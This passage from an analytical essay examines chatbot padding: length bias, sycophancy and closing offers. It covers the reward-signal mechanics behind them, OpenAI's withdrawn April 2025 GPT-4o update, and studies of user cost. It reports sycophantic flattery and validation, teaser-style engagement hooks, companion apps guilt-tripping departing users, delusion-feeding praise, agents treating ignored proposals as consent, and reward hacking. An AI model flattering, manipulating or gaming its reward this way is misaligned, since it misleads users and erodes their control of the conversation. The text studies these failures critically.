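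By contrast, an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, cited by Lamparth's team, suggests that reducing either length bias or sycophancy might reduce the other. Training a chatbot to exploit either one increased both. In the experiment with the 3-billion-parameter chatbot, the length penalty had no clear effect on how often the chatbot abandoned correct answers. It is still unclear how a length penalty affects flattery, and the effect may differ between chatbots.

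### When the extra words are useful

The main objection to correcting for length is that longer answers are often better, since they may contain an explanation, an example or a warning that the user needs. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between length and score may not be zero.

In experiments by Bu and colleagues (2025), summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, two earlier corrections for length bias more than doubled a reward model's error rate on prompts for which people had preferred the longer answer. One of them balanced the training data so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often than shorter ones. A chatbot trained on the resulting score wrote replies averaging 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, its replies won 25% of the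 time and lost 45% of the time against those of a chatbot trained on the uncorrected score.

Zhao and colleagues reply that some of the apparent loss is not real. Their correction lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer. But a reward model that scored answers only by length would get all of those pairs right, so accuracy there should fall when a model relies less on length. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the resulting chatbot did better in comparisons. This is a fair defence of their method, but it doesn't justify corrections that made the chatbot worse.

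A second reply is to define the target more carefully. *One Bias After Another* aims for a score in which verbosity alone never makes a wrong answer beat a right one, rather than a score that ignores length altogether. Retraining on pairs that differ in a single unwanted feature has a similarly narrow purpose. A correction aimed directly at compliments or closing offers would be narrower still, and would leave explanations and warnings alone.

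Bu and colleagues tried a compromise, in which the reward model scores length separately and learns from each prompt how much weight to give that score. GPT-4o preferred the resulting chatbot's replies to those of the uncorrected one by 37% to 28%, and the replies were shorter (228 tokens compared with 261). This method can help a chatbot write more for an essay question than for a trivia question. But if two people type the same question about Mars, length gets the same weight for both, even if one is a teacher preparing a lesson and the other only wants to settle an argument.

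## What company records show: ChatGPT's praise and its closing offers

Experiments can show that training on a reward score produces padding, but not that it caused the padding in a particular commercial chatbot. That depends on how the company trained the chatbot, which outsiders mostly can't see. OpenAI has explained in some detail why an April 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and it publishes dated notes on changes to its models. These records contain good evidence about that episode of flattery but much weaker evidence about closing offers.

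### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that this version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and better use of feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI still considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

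Before releasing each update, OpenAI runs automated tests, has expert staff talk to the model, and tests for safety. It also runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company had not explicitly included it in the hands-on testing, and none of its release tests measured it.

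OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, and a week later called this decision "the wrong call". By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night as a temporary fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI knows about the cause and what it suspects

OpenAI states as fact that it added the thumbs signal, that its tests missed the problem and that it went ahead despite some testers' doubts. These statements deserve a lot of weight because they describe things only the company could know, and they are embarrassing enough that it had little reason to invent them.

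OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each of the changes may have played a part once they were combined. It believes the combination weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' clicks probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. The account doesn't explain what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had.

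The theory of RLHF shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose that a developer's main score takes off 0.3 points for an opening compliment, while a score based on thumbs clicks adds 0.4. If only the main score counts, training at $\beta = 0.1$ cuts the share of replies with a compliment from 10% to about 0.5%. If the main score has a weight of 0.7 and the thumbs score a weight of 0.3, the compliment changes the total by

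$$0.7 \times (-0.3) + 0.3 \times 0.4 = -0.09$$

and the share ends up at about 4%. Adding the thumbs score has made compliments about eight times as common, even though the combined score still counts against them. With equal weights, the compliment would gain 0.05 points and the share would rise to about 15%. A company could therefore release a much more flattering chatbot without ever having rewarded flattery on balance.

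The rollback doesn't confirm this explanation, because it reversed all the changes at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without it but with every other change in place, much as Meta varied only the weight on heart reactions. OpenAI reported no such test. OpenAI says a quick change to the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model, mitigated much of the problem, so the amount of flattery users see depends on those instructions as well as on training.

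The A/B test is also ambiguous. Its result fits the idea that flattery pleases people in the short run, but users were judging a whole model, which may have been better in other ways. OpenAI published no figures from the test and concedes that it lacked the measurements to detect sycophancy. In the matched-pair study by Bharadwaj's team, people chose sycophantic answers only about half the time. Users in OpenAI's test may have liked the new version despite its flattery, or may not have used it long enough to tire of it.

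The episode is decent evidence that an approval-based signal contributed to flattery in a real product. It is weaker evidence about padding, because most of the behaviour that worried OpenAI was agreement and emotional validation, which do far more harm than opening with "Great question!" The account doesn't mention closing offers.

### From "more proactive" to fewer teasers

OpenAI's release note of 25 April 2025 for the same GPT-4o update comes closest to stating an intention to add closing offers. It describes the new version as "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Ending each reply by proposing a next step is one way to guide a conversation, though OpenAI doesn't say it had this in mind. The rollback presumably removed this change along with the flattery, so the change can't by itself explain the closing offers users saw later.

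In August 2025, people circulated what they said was the system prompt for GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released. It included an instruction not to end with "opt-in questions or hedging closers". Others questioned whether the text was authentic. If it was, OpenAI knew about the closing offers at least seven months before mentioning them in its release notes, and had already tried to suppress them.

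Sample answers that OpenAI chose to publish are better evidence. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a post from 3 March, OpenAI announced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model and promised a "more to-the-point conversational style". The post compares the old and new versions' answers to four prompts. For three of the prompts, both versions end by inviting the user to continue, and five of those six invitations begin with "If you want". The fourth prompt asks for a poem, and neither version adds an invitation.

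In one comparison, the user asks about the biggest signing of the baseball off-season. The new version ends a long answer by offering to explain why the off-season felt quieter than expected, which it calls "an interesting signal about MLB's next phase". This teaser hints at an insight but makes the user ask for it. The old version ends in much the same way.

Some of these endings are useful. When a user wants help calculating an arrow's path over a very long distance, the new version's reply ends with a request for the distance and the type of bow, which a realistic calculation requires. The added claim that the result would be "much more interesting" is unnecessary.

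OpenAI praises the new version for no longer opening an answer about dating in San Francisco with the reassurance "you're not broken, and it's not just you". But the new answer is evidently still flattering. Further down, it includes the claims that dating there is harder for "high-quality people" and that the user might not be the problem.

Eight answers are too few to show how often either version ended with an offer. But OpenAI picked them to show off the new model, and its post criticised the old model's openings without commenting on either model's closing invitations. Its writers apparently didn't see those invitations as a fault.

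Thirteen days later, OpenAI announced the update to GPT-5.3 Instant meant to reduce teasers, and gave "If you want…" as an example of the phrasing it wanted to cut. Particle.news, a news-summary site, links the change to widespread complaints. Users on Reddit and similar forums had called the prompts annoying and accused OpenAI of using them to increase engagement. Some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

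Such complaints show that the habit existed and that it annoyed some people a great deal. They don't reliably show how common it was or how most users felt, because someone who finds an offer useful has little reason to post about it. They are even weaker evidence of motive, because users can see that a reply ends with a teaser but not whether OpenAI wanted it there.

### Corrections that don't last

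The March 2026 update is one of many adjustments to ChatGPT's manner. The table lists the main ones from OpenAI's release notes. The last entry comes from *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects such announcements.

| Date | Model | Change that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | GPT-4o | More enthusiastic use of emojis |
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o | Slightly more concise, with fewer emojis |
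| 25 April 2025 | GPT-4o | More proactive (withdrawn within days for sycophancy) |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured, with the most important information first |
| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer caveats and needless refusals |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer overly long replies |
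| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6, for some users | More concise and less flattering |

OpenAI can evidently strengthen or weaken these traits quickly. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational and then, 19 days later, more measured. It also had to reduce flattery again in GPT-6, a year and a half after withdrawing the GPT-4o update. This pattern is equally consistent with a reward score that keeps pushing new models towards the same habits and with new models learning from replies that older ones wrote.

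Adjusting one trait can disturb another. In June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini meant to improve the length of its replies. It withdrew the version in less than a week because its monitoring software had detected more content that broke or might break its rules. OpenAI didn't explain the connection. The case fits the warning by Lamparth and colleagues that correcting for length can have side effects elsewhere, although the increase may have had nothing to do with length.

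OpenAI's release notes are an incomplete record. After the GPT-4o episode, the company admitted that its notes had contained too little information about what it had changed. In an August 2024 note, it announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, and said it would like to describe exactly how the replies differed but was still researching how to measure such things. The notes don't mention closing offers before March 2026, but ChatGPT's use of them may have changed earlier.

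There is little evidence about the newest models. The GPT-6 update of October 2026 applies to signed-out ChatGPT users and those on the Free and Go plans. On the Plus and Pro plans, it affects only the model that subscribers get after reaching their GPT-6 message limit. OpenAI gave no figures and no reason for leaving the main model on those plans unchanged, and its note on the update doesn't mention closing offers.

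In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol generate fewer tokens than their predecessors on demanding tasks. This may have little to do with padding, because models of this kind write out hidden reasoning before they answer. That reasoning could have become shorter while the answers kept as many pleasantries as before.

### Four explanations for the closing offers

One explanation is that closing offers earn a higher reward score. OpenAI has confirmed that it trains on a mixture of signals. In 2025 these covered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and in line with its *Model Spec*, and whether users liked them. Several of these signals could favour an offer. A model that grades helpfulness might count an offer as extra help. A score for following the *Model Spec* could also favour some closings, since the October 2025 version contained approved replies that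 end with a question. Those closings would then come from a reward signal that reflected the company's policy rather than users' approval.

Neither OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update nor its release notes link closing offers to any reward signal. Training for approval in particular may not encourage them, since Meta's chatbot asked about half as many closing questions when it was trained to attract heart reactions from users.

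Imitation is just as plausible, since existing models write some of the example answers that OpenAI trains new ones on. The published answers from GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant are similar, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because imitation and shared reward signals would both make them similar.

Hidden instructions could also cause closing offers. For example, the system prompt that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational might have made them more frequent. But if the alleged GPT-5 prompt is genuine, OpenAI used it to suppress closing offers, which suggests that the habit came from training.

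The instructions for ChatGPT don't apply in the API, the service that lets developers build their own products on the model, so an outsider could use it to partly test whether hidden instructions cause the closing offers. If the offers continued there, hidden instructions would be a less likely cause. They would still be possible because, as OpenAI (2025) disclosed in the October version of the *Model Spec*, the company may add system messages in the API too, and developers may not know they exist.

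Annoyed users tend to favour a commercial explanation. A teaser gets the user to send another message, and a company may want people to spend more time with its product. OpenAI has publicly committed not to train for this. In September 2025 it added a section called "No other objectives" to the *Model Spec*. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes this as a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" lets OpenAI judge which extra time is good for the user, and outsiders can't check whether it keeps the commitment.

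Some of OpenAI's conduct is evidence against a deliberate plan to prolong conversations. It announced a reduction in teasers and advertised GPT-5.4 as finishing work "with less back and forth". Releasebot's entry on GPT-6 lists message limits even for Plus and Pro subscribers, so extra turns are probably expensive to provide. But a company can lose money on individual messages and still gain from users who form a habit and keep paying.

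OpenAI's commercial interest in usage could make closing offers more common without anyone planning it. The company's A/B tests compare usage patterns as well as ratings. If OpenAI prefers candidate models that people use more, and closing offers lead people to send more messages, then models that make more offers will tend to be chosen, even if no reward signal favoured offers during training. This is best-of-$n$ selection applied to whole models instead of drafts. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gives to usage, so the size of this effect is unknown. In the GPT-4o episode, however, good A/B results did outweigh the doubts of expert testers.

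These explanations could all be true. Closing offers might enter through the example answers, become more common because graders mildly like them, survive because they don't hurt A/B test results, and then lead the company to instruct the model to use fewer. From the public record, each step seems possible, but none is established as a cause. The evidence that approval signals contributed to flattery in April 2025 is stronger, because the company named the signal and described its likely effect.

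### What the companies' rules now ask for

On 29 October 2026, the day it announced the less flattering version of GPT-6, OpenAI published a major revision of its *Model Spec*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version drops most of the detailed guidance on style and lets style adapt to what people prefer, but keeps firmer defaults on objectivity. A user can ask the model to argue for a particular view, but the model shouldn't adopt that view merely because the user seems to want to hear it.

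The firmer default covers the agreement part of sycophancy, while compliments and closing offers seem to count as style, which now depends on the user's preferences. This could work well for users who state their preferences. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports new guidance on using past chats and memories, so someone who has once asked ChatGPT to stop offering tables might not have to ask again. But the model has to infer the preferences of users who never state them. If it treats a friendly reply or a thumbs-up as a request for more warmth, it could learn to flatter that user in particular.

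The new version's five core values also include human agency, which Newsroom America describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A closing offer can help with that by telling users about an option they didn't know they had, but a teaser doesn't, because it leaves out the information they need to decide whether to continue.

In practice, the new rules could lead to either more or fewer closing offers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on the changes, quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Mowshowitz also reports that the model should check with users when there is a new opportunity they might want, which is what closing offers are presented as doing. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models increasingly need to go beyond their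 specific instructions. A model that follows this advice will write more unrequested text, some of it useful.

One of the deletions is relevant to closing questions, because the approved reply about planetary orbits, which ended with a question about astronomy, appeared under a heading about curiosity. Mowshowitz notes that "be curious" no longer has its own section and considers the change a mistake because he sees curiosity as more than a matter of style.

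Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its chatbot, Claude, called a constitution. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI mainly sets rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. When a rule forbids a phrase, a user can point to the phrase as a violation. An appeal to good character also covers phrases that nobody thought to forbid, but it makes it harder to say whether a particular closing offer falls short.

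Neither kind of document shows how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI's *Model Spec* already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI explains that the document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and that training can accidentally teach a model to break the rules. The *Model Spec* also deliberately omits the details of how OpenAI trains for each behaviour. An outsider can use it to argue that a teaser is a fault, but not to find out which part of the training produced the teaser.

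## What padding costs users in time and in control of the conversation

A closing offer takes a few seconds to read, and a useful one can save the user much more time than that. Complaints about ChatGPT show that some people find such offers irritating, but they don't show whether users lose more time than they gain. Finding out requires a way to weigh the effort of a conversation against what the user gets from it.

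### Success minus effort

Researchers had the same problem in the 1990s with telephone systems that gave out train times. One system might give the right answer more often, while another got there in fewer turns. Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997) proposed a framework called PARADISE, which scores a spoken dialogue system by subtracting the costs of the dialogue from its success:

$$\text{performance} = \alpha\, N(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\, N(c_i)$$

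$\kappa$ measures how often the system and the caller end up with the right details, such as the city and departure time, after allowing for lucky guesses. Each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of turns, the time taken or the share of turns used to correct mistakes. $N$ rescales every measure to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that turns and seconds can be combined. Researchers set the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$ by asking users how satisfied they were, then fitting a regression that predicts satisfaction from success and costs.

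By this standard, padding makes a chatbot less efficient when it adds reading time or turns without improving how the task goes. The usual reward score includes no penalty for the added time or turns.

PARADISE is less suited to judging flattery because it derives its weights from users' satisfaction. If people don't notice the time they lose to filler, that time gets little weight. If flattering systems also hold longer conversations, the regression could even make length look like a benefit. Time is therefore worth measuring separately.

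### When a closing offer pays for itself

Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute on average, according to a review of reading studies by Brysbaert (2019). At that speed, a 25-word closing offer takes about 6 seconds to read. Suppose that accepting it saves the user 20 seconds, roughly the difference between typing "yes" and typing a 13-word request at 40 words a minute. If users accept with probability $p$, the average saving in seconds is

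$$20p - 6.3$$

The offer saves time overall only if users accept it more than about 32% of the time (6.3/20). If they accept one offer in ten, they lose about 4 seconds per offer on average.

Shorter offers need fewer takers, as the same calculation shows:

| Closing offer | Reading time | Acceptance rate needed if accepting saves 20 seconds | Acceptance rate needed if accepting saves 5 seconds |
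|---|---|---|---|
| A 25-word offer | 6.3 seconds | 32% | Never pays |
| The 13-word offer of a table of moons | 3.3 seconds | 16% | 66% |
| "Want to know more?" | 1.0 second | 5% | 20% |

The last column fits vague offers. "Want to know more?" takes very little time to read, but it also saves very little, because a user can type "tell me more" in about 5 seconds.

The time users lose to padding is easy to overlook because each delay is so short. A 25-word closing offer takes about 6 seconds to read, and that is the only delay a labeller notices when comparing two answers. Someone who reads 20 replies a day, each with such an offer, spends about two minutes a day on the offers, or nearly 13 hours a year.

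The calculation assumes that users read the offers, but many people probably learn to skip the last line. That saves them time, but they may miss a useful offer or a warning that comes last.

Closing offers save time only for users who would otherwise have typed the request themselves. Some users who accept would never have thought of it, and they spend extra time reading the follow-up, about 50 seconds for 200 words. They may find it well worth reading, or may have accepted out of idle curiosity. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that offers save time.

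Teasers are the worst kind of padding. The earlier example, "One of these moons is doomed, and the reason surprises most people. Want to hear it?", is 16 words long, while "Phobos is slowly spiralling towards Mars and will eventually break apart" gives the user the information in 11. Users who ignore the teaser have read more words and learned less, and those who accept it spend an extra turn on something the chatbot could have already told them.

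### Longer replies in a user study

Few studies directly measure how much time or control users lose to padding. In the writing study by Wu and colleagues, people finished about a tenth sooner with a chatbot trained with a penalty for each token, but its training also differed in other ways.

Abukar, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared three styles of assistant in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking*. They asked 26 people to plan a trip to Turkey, choose a smartphone and assess a claim about a detox diet, using a different assistant for each task. All three assistants ran on GPT-4.1 with different system prompts. One asked for an energetic, sociable style, another for a structured, careful one, and the third was neutral.

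| Style | Average words per reply | Average turns | User's share of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 146 | 4.19 | 15.5% |
| Neutral | 115 | 4.31 | 18.8% |
| Careful | 90 | 4.85 | 21.0% |

The sociable assistant wrote roughly 613 words per conversation and the careful one 438, based on multiplying words per turn by the number of turns. At 238 words a minute, the difference takes about 45 seconds to read. The sociable assistant needed fewer turns, but that doesn't seem to have saved users any typing. The shares in the table imply that they wrote 110 to 120 words in total with each assistant. Their share of the conversation was smaller with the sociable assistant because it wrote more.

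This doesn't show that the extra words were padding, because the prompts changed much more than length, and a sociable reply may have included more suggestions. The researchers also told all three assistants to keep their early replies concise, because in pilot tests a complete first answer tended to end the conversation. So the number of turns partly reflects the study's design.

The participants' comments show that follow-up questions can help with one task and get in the way of another. One person planning the trip praised the sociable assistant for asking follow-up questions that matched their next task. Another, shopping for a phone with the careful assistant, complained that it "kept asking me questions when I wanted some quick recommendations". Abukar and colleagues counted five comments in favour of follow-up questions and four against. The most common complaint, with seven mentions,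 was that an assistant was too chatty or not direct enough.

### How people end conversations

Padding takes users' time and also reduces user agency, their control over the conversation, which includes deciding when it ends. People normally settle that together. *Opening Up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973), a study of telephone calls, found that callers rarely just stop talking. One of them says a word such as "okay" or "well" that adds nothing new, which gives the other a chance to bring up anything still unmentioned. If the other person has nothing to add, they exchange goodbyes.

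A specific closing offer introduces a new topic when the user may be about to leave. "Anything else?" can serve the same purpose while leaving the choice of topic to the user, who can decline in one word. On the telephone, it would be rude to hang up without responding to an offer, but a chatbot user can close the window. This makes an unwanted offer easier to escape, and it also makes a closing ritual less necessary.

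Even a brief closing offer like "Anything else?" becomes tiresome when repeated. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) describes Chorus, a chat assistant whose replies came from groups of paid online workers. In its first month, 59 people held 320 conversations with it. The workers often couldn't tell whether a user had finished, and they differed on when to ask, so users might get the question several times in a row.

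One user asked what to eat after dental surgery. After the second "Is there anything else?", the user replied, "Maybe not now.. Why keep asking?" Another user thanked the workers for recommending a show, and a worker asked whether the user needed food on the way. These are single examples, and the researchers didn't measure how many users minded. They present the repeated questions mainly as a sign that the workers were uncertain.

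The workers' pay may also have contributed. They earned points towards a bonus for proposing messages, having them accepted and waiting with an idle user, which gave them a reason to keep conversations open. The study doesn't test whether they acted on it.

In another conversation, a user said no to further help. The workers asked if the user was sure, then suggested typing "EXIT" to leave or "CATS" for cat jokes. The user typed "CATS". This would be a success in a simple count of accepted offers, and the user may well have enjoyed the jokes. But it also shows that people can want something only because it was offered, so acceptance doesn't prove that the user had wanted to continue.

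Stronger evidence comes from companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular apps respond when users say goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the apps used tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss by leaving. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, the most effective of these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by as much as 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect, rather than enjoyment, and the tactics also made people more inclined to give up the app.

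The hint at something the user would miss is effectively a teaser, so this is good evidence that a teaser can delay someone who has decided to leave. A teaser at the end of an answer about Mars is much milder and usually appears before the user has shown any sign of leaving, so its effect is probably smaller.

### What becomes of ignored offers

Control of a conversation also includes deciding what gets done. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to a chatbot's proposals in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers sampled about 1,800 English conversations with at least three user messages and used language models to find and classify the proposals, which numbered 395.

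| User's response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on with the proposed activity without explicitly agreeing | 163 | 41.3% |
| Ignored the proposal | 96 | 24.3% |
| Changed it | 85 | 21.5% |
| Explicitly accepted it | 29 | 7.3% |
| Rejected it | 14 | 3.5% |
| Accepted it within limits | 8 | 2.0% |

A proposal here is a choice the chatbot makes about how it will proceed, which may include some closing offers but not all of them. Users accepted about half of the proposals in some form. If they accepted closing offers as often, a 25-word offer that saves 20 seconds would be worth making, but the result may not carry over. The sample also leaves out conversations that ended after one or two user messages, and it counts a proposal only if the user wrote something afterwards. It therefore misses users who left without responding, who are the most likely to have found an offer useless.

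Users ignored proposals about seven times as often as they rejected them, which makes sense if ignoring a proposal takes less effort than saying no. A developer who treats silence as consent or lack of objection would misread most of the people who didn't want the proposal.

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents make this mistake. In one of their 160 scripted scenarios, an assistant says that from now on it will accept invitations whenever the user's calendar is free. The user agrees in one version, but in another ignores the proposal and asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Later, a colleague invites the user for birthday drinks. The agent should accept in the first version and ask the user in the second.

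An agent passed a pair only if it got both versions right. Four small, inexpensive models passed 3–14% of the pairs, even with the whole conversation history. They were also 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to take the proposed action if the user had never responded to the proposal than if nobody had made it.

Assistants that keep notes about a user can record proposals the user ignored as facts. The researchers also tested two complete personal assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which write such notes for later conversations. Of the ignored proposals they stored, these assistants recorded 86–100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. They didn't store every proposal, so the share of all ignored proposals recorded this way was roughly 19–63%, depending on the assistant and the underlying model. Switching memory on made the assistants 4 to 14 percentage points more likely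 to act on ignored proposals, but it also spared users some needless questions about arrangements they had accepted.

The scripts deal with standing arrangements, which matter more than an offer to make a table. If ChatGPT recorded an ignored offer of a table as a liking for tables, the user would get some unwanted tables. Even this small mistake would be hard to trace, because the user never said anything that could have caused it. If the chatbot then offered more tables, further ignored offers could reinforce the mistake.

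The problem looks fixable. Chen and colleagues added a separate record of which proposals the user had accepted and a check before any important action. With the full conversation history, the share of pairs the agents handled correctly rose from 6% to 56% for one model and from 13% to 49% for another.

### Engagement hooks

Some closings harm users by keeping them talking when they would be better off stopping. The benchmark *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these engagement hooks, which it defines as any tactics that prolong the conversation, encourage the user to return or foster emotional dependence beyond what the user asked for. Examples include cliffhangers and reminders that the chatbot is always available.

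A teaser easily fits this definition, but an ordinary closing offer fits only if it prolongs the conversation after it has stopped being useful to the user, and someone has to judge that from the text.

The benchmark contains 969 opening messages, mostly casual or personal, taken or adapted from WildChat. The researchers generated replies from 26 models and had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, check them for up to nine kinds of fault. Claude found engagement hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them, while GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79.3% of the same replies.

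Neither figure shows how common hooks are in everyday use, because the researchers chose messages that had already produced a fault in at least one older model and checked each message only for the faults it was known to provoke. The gap between the judges is also a reason not to rely on a single percentage. In a small check with 20 replies, two people using the same definition agreed with each other 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 57.5%, so GPT-5.4's higher figure for hooks is probably the less accurate one. Slightly rewording the user's message changed the verdict on hooks in 14 of 36 comparisons, more than for any other fault.

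Engagement hooks seem to matter more as conversations go on. The researchers also collected 229 WildChat conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable but a later one wasn't. Of the 273 faults they confirmed there, 126 were hooks, far more than any other kind. Testing only first replies would therefore miss many hooks.

The benchmark measures what chatbots write, and its creators say it doesn't measure harm to users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) looked at harm more directly in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysing more than 391,000 messages from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking.

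In these logs, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. Conversations tended to continue longer after such messages. The link was stronger for romantic messages from either the user or the chatbot, after which the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.

These are correlations, so grand praise may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have drawn more praise from the chatbot. The 19 people are also far from typical, since the researchers sought out users who had come to harm. The logs show how extreme flattery can become and that it accompanies very long conversations, but they provide little evidence about ordinary users, such as someone who asks about tax and is told "Great question!"

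### Flattery and users' judgement

Some experiments suggest that praise affects people even when they know it is empty. In *Silicon Sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had people play a guessing game with a computer that commented on their contributions. Participants who were told that the praise was unrelated to their performance still felt better, thought they had performed better and rated the computer more highly than those who got neutral comments. The effects were about as strong as when participants believed the praise was sincere.

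This is close to the effect of an opening compliment, though a single session in the 1990s can't show how people respond to repeated praise. If praise makes people feel better, it isn't purely harmful, but it may also give them too high an opinion of their own work or of the computer.

The evidence of harm is clearer when a chatbot takes the user's side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 1,604 people considered personal conflicts. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

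People who are worse off in this way may therefore rate the chatbot higher, so neither satisfaction surveys nor thumbs-up clicks reliably detect the problem. The experiments tested the effects of approving what the user had done, which goes well beyond politeness. It remains unclear whether an opening compliment has any such effect when the rest of the answer is frank.

A friendly style can also change how much people rely on a chatbot. In the study by Abukar and colleagues, participants rated how much they trusted a sociable assistant and a neutral one, and how willing they were to delegate to each. For planning a trip, the sociable assistant averaged 5.62 and the neutral one 4.50. For choosing a phone, the sociable assistant averaged 4.72 and the neutral one 5.94. Both assistants used the same underlying model, so these differences came from manner and content rather than ability. The study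 had only 26 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### The case for unrequested help

The best argument for closing offers is that people can't ask for something they don't know about. Someone new to chatbots may not realise that a chatbot can turn an answer into a table, check a spreadsheet or rewrite a letter in plainer language. A single offer could save that person hours over the following months, far more than the 20 seconds in the example above. The benefit shrinks once the user knows what the chatbot can do, but the offers take just as long to read. This is a reason to make offers early on and fewer later.

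One experiment gives some idea of how large the benefit can be. Tabalba, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *ArticulatePro*, asked 12 pairs of people to explore climate data from Hawaii, for example to find good farmland. Each pair spent 30 minutes with each of two versions of a voice assistant. One made charts only on request, while the other also listened to the conversation and made charts nobody had asked for.

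Pairs made an average of 32 observations about the data with the proactive version and 16 with the other, and eleven of the 12 pairs made more with the proactive one. Pairs also talked more with it, but that explains only part of the increase, since observations rose from about 7% of their remarks to about 12%. The researchers didn't check whether the observations were correct.

The proactive version may also have helped people get started. The researchers had deliberately not taught participants how to ask for charts. Pairs who began with the proactive version made their first request after about 50 seconds on average, versus about 106 seconds for pairs who began with the other version. With six pairs in each group, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that seeing unrequested charts taught people what they could ask for.

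Despite these results, 15 of the 24 participants preferred the version that waited for requests. This is weak evidence that unrequested help annoys people even when it works, because 21 of the 24 preferred whichever version they had used last. All 12 people who used the proactive version first preferred the other one, and 9 of the 12 who used the proactive version second preferred it.

The assistant in this experiment made a chart without asking whether anyone wanted one and placed it at the edge of the screen, where people could use it or ignore it without saying anything. A closing offer requires the user to decide and reply before getting anything. Chatbots could similarly demand less of users by showing suggestions as buttons beneath the answer, which are easier to skip than a sentence within it. When the extra material is short, the chatbot can just include it.

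Some people also value warmth. Someone planning a holiday or going through a bad week may want a few friendly words along with the correct answer. Abukar and colleagues found that participants who were more extraverted than conscientious tended to trust the sociable assistant more relative to the careful one, while those who were more conscientious than extraverted tended to do the reverse. A chatbot that dropped every pleasantry would suit some users and put off others.

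Participants in the same study strongly liked the idea of choosing an assistant's style themselves, and liked automatic adaptation almost as much. For closing offers, a setting is safer, because a chatbot that adapts automatically has to guess what users want from how they respond, and users most often decline an offer by ignoring it.

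## Is padding a form of specification gaming?

Researchers use the terms specification gaming and reward hacking for cases where training exploits a flaw in the score. Some padding fits these terms well, but there is too little evidence to say whether ChatGPT's closing offers do. A developer who wants to remove unwanted closing offers needs to know whether training exploited such a flaw or the chatbot is behaving as intended, although each offer takes readers the same six seconds either way.

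### The boat that never finished its race

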